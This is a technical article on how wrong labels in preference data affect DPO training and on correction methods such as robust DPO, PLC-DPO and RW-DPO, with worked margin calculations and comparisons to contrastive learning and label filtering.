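Only 7% of all labels are wrong in this example. If the same number of errors were spread at random, the margin would be 2.59 everywhere and every ranking would be right. Collecting more data from the same annotators reinforces the reversed preference. A model too weak to detect the property would treat all the pairs alike and rank them correctly, so a more capable model can rank less accurately here.

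Experiments on reinforcement learning show a similar contrast, though they involve rewards for single answers instead of preference pairs. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B, however, collapsed with only 30% reversed. In another study, the wrong answers in the answer key came from the model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers grew, and a correction for random errors didn't help even when the researchers gave it the true error rates.

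### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

If wrong labels are random and their rate is known, a developer can remove their average effect from the loss. Chowdhury and colleagues called their method robust DPO. It replaces the loss on each pair with

L*(m) = [ (1 − e) · L(m) − e · L(−m) ] / (1 − 2e)

where m is now the margin of the response that the label marks as chosen. To see why this works, take a pair whose correct label would give a loss of L(m). The label is right with probability 1 − e, giving L*(m), and wrong with probability e, giving L*(−m). In the average of the two, the L(−m) terms cancel, and the coefficient of L(m) is [(1 − e)² − e²]/(1 − 2e), which equals 1. The expected loss is therefore exactly the loss with clean labels, which is what statisticians mean by an unbiased estimate.

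The formula becomes simpler because L(−m) is always equal to L(m) + m:

L*(m) = L(m) − m · e / (1 − 2e)

Robust DPO is ordinary DPO plus a constant reward for increasing the margin. With an assumed label error rate e of 0.1, this adds 0.125 to the weight of every pair, including the mislabelled ones, which then push the model harder in the wrong direction. The correction works only because right labels outnumber wrong ones. The extra reward also doesn't shrink as the margin grows, so a model that can fit each pair separately could increase the margins on wrong labels without limit.

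An older method, conservative DPO, changes the loss in the opposite direction. It treats each label as having probability e of being wrong and minimizes (1 − e) · L(m) + e · L(−m), which equals L(m) + e · m. The added term penalizes large margins. If 10% of the labels are wrong and e is set to 0.1, the best-fitting margin falls from 2.20 to 1.52, so the method makes the model even less confident than the errors alone would.

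Robust DPO fails when the error rate varies with content. Suppose the loss assumes a rate of e, but the actual rate in some group of pairs is q. Averaging over right and wrong labels gives a best-fitting margin of

m = ln( (1 − q − e) / (q − e) )

for any group in which q is above e. In the example above, the overall rate is 7%, so a developer would set e to 0.07. For the pairs with q at 0.7, the margin becomes ln(0.23/0.63) = −1.01, which is more strongly reversed than the −0.85 without any correction. The formula assumes that most labels are right and strengthens whatever the majority of labels in each group indicate.

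A judge may make more mistakes when the better response comes first than when it comes second, but this difference in error rates is harmless. A lemma in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that such errors are equivalent to errors at a single rate, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary. Errors that depend on the responses' content don't average out this way. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss with a separate error probability for each pair, but the loss can only be as good as the estimates of those probabilities.

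Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, tested the failure in simulations with a linear model. They concentrated the wrong labels on pairs with a certain irrelevant feature and skewed the distribution of features. Averaged over error rates from 10% to 40%, the learned weights pointed about 34 degrees away from the true ones with both plain and robust DPO. The best method without information about which labels were wrong reduced the angle only to 32 degrees. With correct labels, the angle was about 9 degrees.

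### Experiments with flipped labels

Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on a simple task: GPT-2 large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive the results were. They reversed the labels on 40% of 10,000 preference pairs. After 1,000 training steps, plain DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels. The task suits the correction unusually well, because they kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment and reversed labels at random.

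Luo's team ran a harder test on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They reversed up to 30% of the labels at random and set the assumed error rate in robust and conservative DPO to the true rate. They used a reward model to compare each trained model's answers with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels. The table gives win rates, averaged over three seeds.

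| Method | No labels reversed | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Robust DPO recovered only part of the loss, even though the errors were random and it was given the error rate. Conservative DPO did worse than making no correction, which fits the calculation above.

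The last two methods look for individual errors. PLC-DPO comes from Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, and compares each pair's current margin with the recent average. If the margin is unusually high, the method trusts the label. If it is unusually low, the method mostly trains on the reversed label, and if it is close to the average, it may discourage a preference in either direction. RW-DPO, from Luo and colleagues, gives each pair a weight w between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the label as

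w · σ(m) + (1 − w) · σ(−m)

At w = 1, RW-DPO is the same as ordinary DPO. At 0.5 the pair has no effect, and at 0 the label is reversed. A penalty keeps w at 1 unless the model's preference clearly contradicts the label. With the settings used for the language model, w never fell below 0.54, so RW-DPO reduced the influence of suspicious pairs but never reversed their labels.

Luo's measurements suggest that these methods did not reliably find the wrong labels. PLC-DPO spread its correction evenly, so when 20% of labels were reversed, only 20% of the correction went to reversed pairs. Cho and colleagues, however, had found that their method distinguished reversed pairs from others better than chance. RW-DPO was more selective, but it flagged only about 30% of the reversed pairs, and at least half of the pairs it flagged had their original labels. Both methods also beat plain DPO when no labels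 were reversed, so some of their advantage must come from something other than repairing the reversed labels. They may be correcting mistakes in the original data or preventing DPO from fitting some pairs too closely. The win rates also depend on a single reward model as judge, and the trained models became slightly worse at ranking pairs with clean labels.

### How hard it is to change a model's ranking

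The effect of a wrong label also depends on what the model already prefers. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Four well-known preference-trained models did so for only 40% to 42% of the pairs in one data set, or 53% to 54% after an adjustment for length.

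They then trained three models with DPO on a data set of human preferences. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, the models had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in the loss came from pairs that were already ranked correctly. DPO rewards increasing the chosen response's relative probability, which can rise a lot without changing which response is more probable.

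Chen and colleagues derived the exact margin a pair must reach before DPO puts it in the right order. That margin is β · c, where c is the log-probability of the rejected response minus that of the chosen one under the reference model. With β at 0.1 and c at 5, the margin has to reach 0.5, which corresponds to a loss of 0.47. With c at 50, which is plausible for long responses of different lengths, the margin has to reach 5, which corresponds to a loss of 0.007. The pair's weight in the update is then also 0.007, so training on that pair has almost stopped.

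This resistance should also protect the model from wrong labels. If the reference model already gives a correct response a much higher probability than a wrong one, a few reversed labels are unlikely to make the trained model prefer the wrong one. Chen's team didn't test this. The protection is also limited, because a model's answers can get worse even if its ranking of two particular responses doesn't change, as the falling win rates in Luo's experiment show.

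Other work suggests that no pair is good or bad for every model. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated each pair's influence by comparing its gradient with the average gradient on a set of validation pairs. If the two point the same way, training on the pair should lower the validation loss. Reversing a pair's label reverses the direction of its gradient, so if the correctly labelled pair would have helped, the mislabelled version should have negative influence.

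Zhang and colleagues divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued DPO training of two small models on each third separately. Pairs with the lowest influence raised the loss on test pairs, as we would expect if their labels were wrong or ambiguous, although nobody checked the labels. Pairs with the highest influence helped at first but led to overfitting, and the middle third gave the steadiest improvement. The same pair could help one model and harm the other. Another method, which takes less compute, selects pairs for each model based on its current margins and losses. It kept 50% to 64% of the data and raised win rates by an average of 13.58% compared with training on all of it.

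### False negatives in contrastive learning

Contrastive learning has a similar labelling problem. The negatives for a photograph are usually other photographs chosen at random, so some are false negatives, which show the same kind of object. With ten equally common kinds of object, about a tenth of the negatives are false.

In *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (2020), Chuang and colleagues corrected for this without identifying the false negatives. If a share τ of all images are of the same kind as the one in question, then the average of any quantity over the true negatives is

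( average over all images − τ · average over images of the same kind ) / ( 1 − τ )

"Debiased Contrastive Learning" estimates the average of an exponential function of similarity over true negatives. This function measures how strongly each negative pushes the original image's representation away. Suppose its average is 1.4 over all images and 5 over images of the same kind, which make up a fraction τ = 0.1 of the total. Its average over true negatives is then (1.4 − 0.1 × 5)/0.9 = 1.0. The paper estimates the average for images of the same kind from further altered versions of the same photograph. The correction in Robinson's method for hard negatives builds on this formula.

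Robust DPO uses the same idea: it also subtracts the expected contribution of the errors and rescales the rest. Both methods require the error rate, and neither finds the individual mistakes. But altered photographs show what a false negative looks like, while preference data has no similar supply of pairs known to be mislabelled. In contrastive learning, a false negative is also only one of many negatives for the same image. A preference pair has a single rejected response, so if that response is correct, the pair has no good negative to offset it.

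### What filtering removes

Dropping pairs with doubtful labels can reduce labelling errors, but these are often the hard pairs from which a model could learn most. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a developer removes every pair whose label differs from a model's ranking. If the model ranks 75% of pairs correctly, whether or not they are mislabelled, the filter removes 75 wrong labels and 225 right ones. The share of wrong labels falls from 10% to 3.6%, but the 225 correctly labelled pairs are the ones the model ranked wrongly, so the filter removes labels that could have corrected its mistakes.

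A better model would help only up to a point. Luo and colleagues calculated how well anyone could tell a reversed label from a correct one if they knew the true margin d and both were equally likely beforehand. The lowest possible error rate with a single label is

1 / ( 1 + e^|d| )

where e is now the base of natural logarithms. This gives 0.7% at a margin of 5, but 27% at a margin of 1 and 50% for a tie. When two responses are nearly equal in quality, a surprising label may simply reflect a close call.

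Cho and colleagues argue for correcting suspicious labels instead of discarding the pairs. In their ablation on ordinary UltraFeedback data, the full method won 59.0% of comparisons against DPO, averaged over four benchmarks. A version that only reduced the weight of uncertain pairs won 53.4%, and one that could not reverse labels won 51.6%. This supports correction over filtering, but the reason is less clear because Luo found that the corrections fell evenly on right and wrong labels. Zhang's results favour selection, but the method chose pairs to suit a particular model instead of simply removing disputed ones.

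Asking a second annotator gives independent evidence, but keeping only the pairs on which both agree removes hard pairs more often than easy ones. If each annotator has a 5% chance of error on easy pairs and a 40% chance on hard ones, this filter removes about 10% of the easy pairs and 48% of the hard ones, and 31% of the remaining hard pairs still have the wrong label. Even a majority of five annotators would mislabel 32% of the hard pairs. Recording how the votes split would let a developer keep the hard pairs and train towards a small margin instead of treating the majority's choice as certain.

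Filtering takes less work when a program checks the answers. Rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers, so a developer only has to recheck the ones they reject. Xu and colleagues trained a small language model to do this during reinforcement learning. According to Gupta and Joshi, this model raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. In preference data, the same check would prevent a correct answer from becoming a rejected response because of a stray full stop. It would not remove any answers that are actually wrong, provided that the second checker doesn't approve wrong answers.
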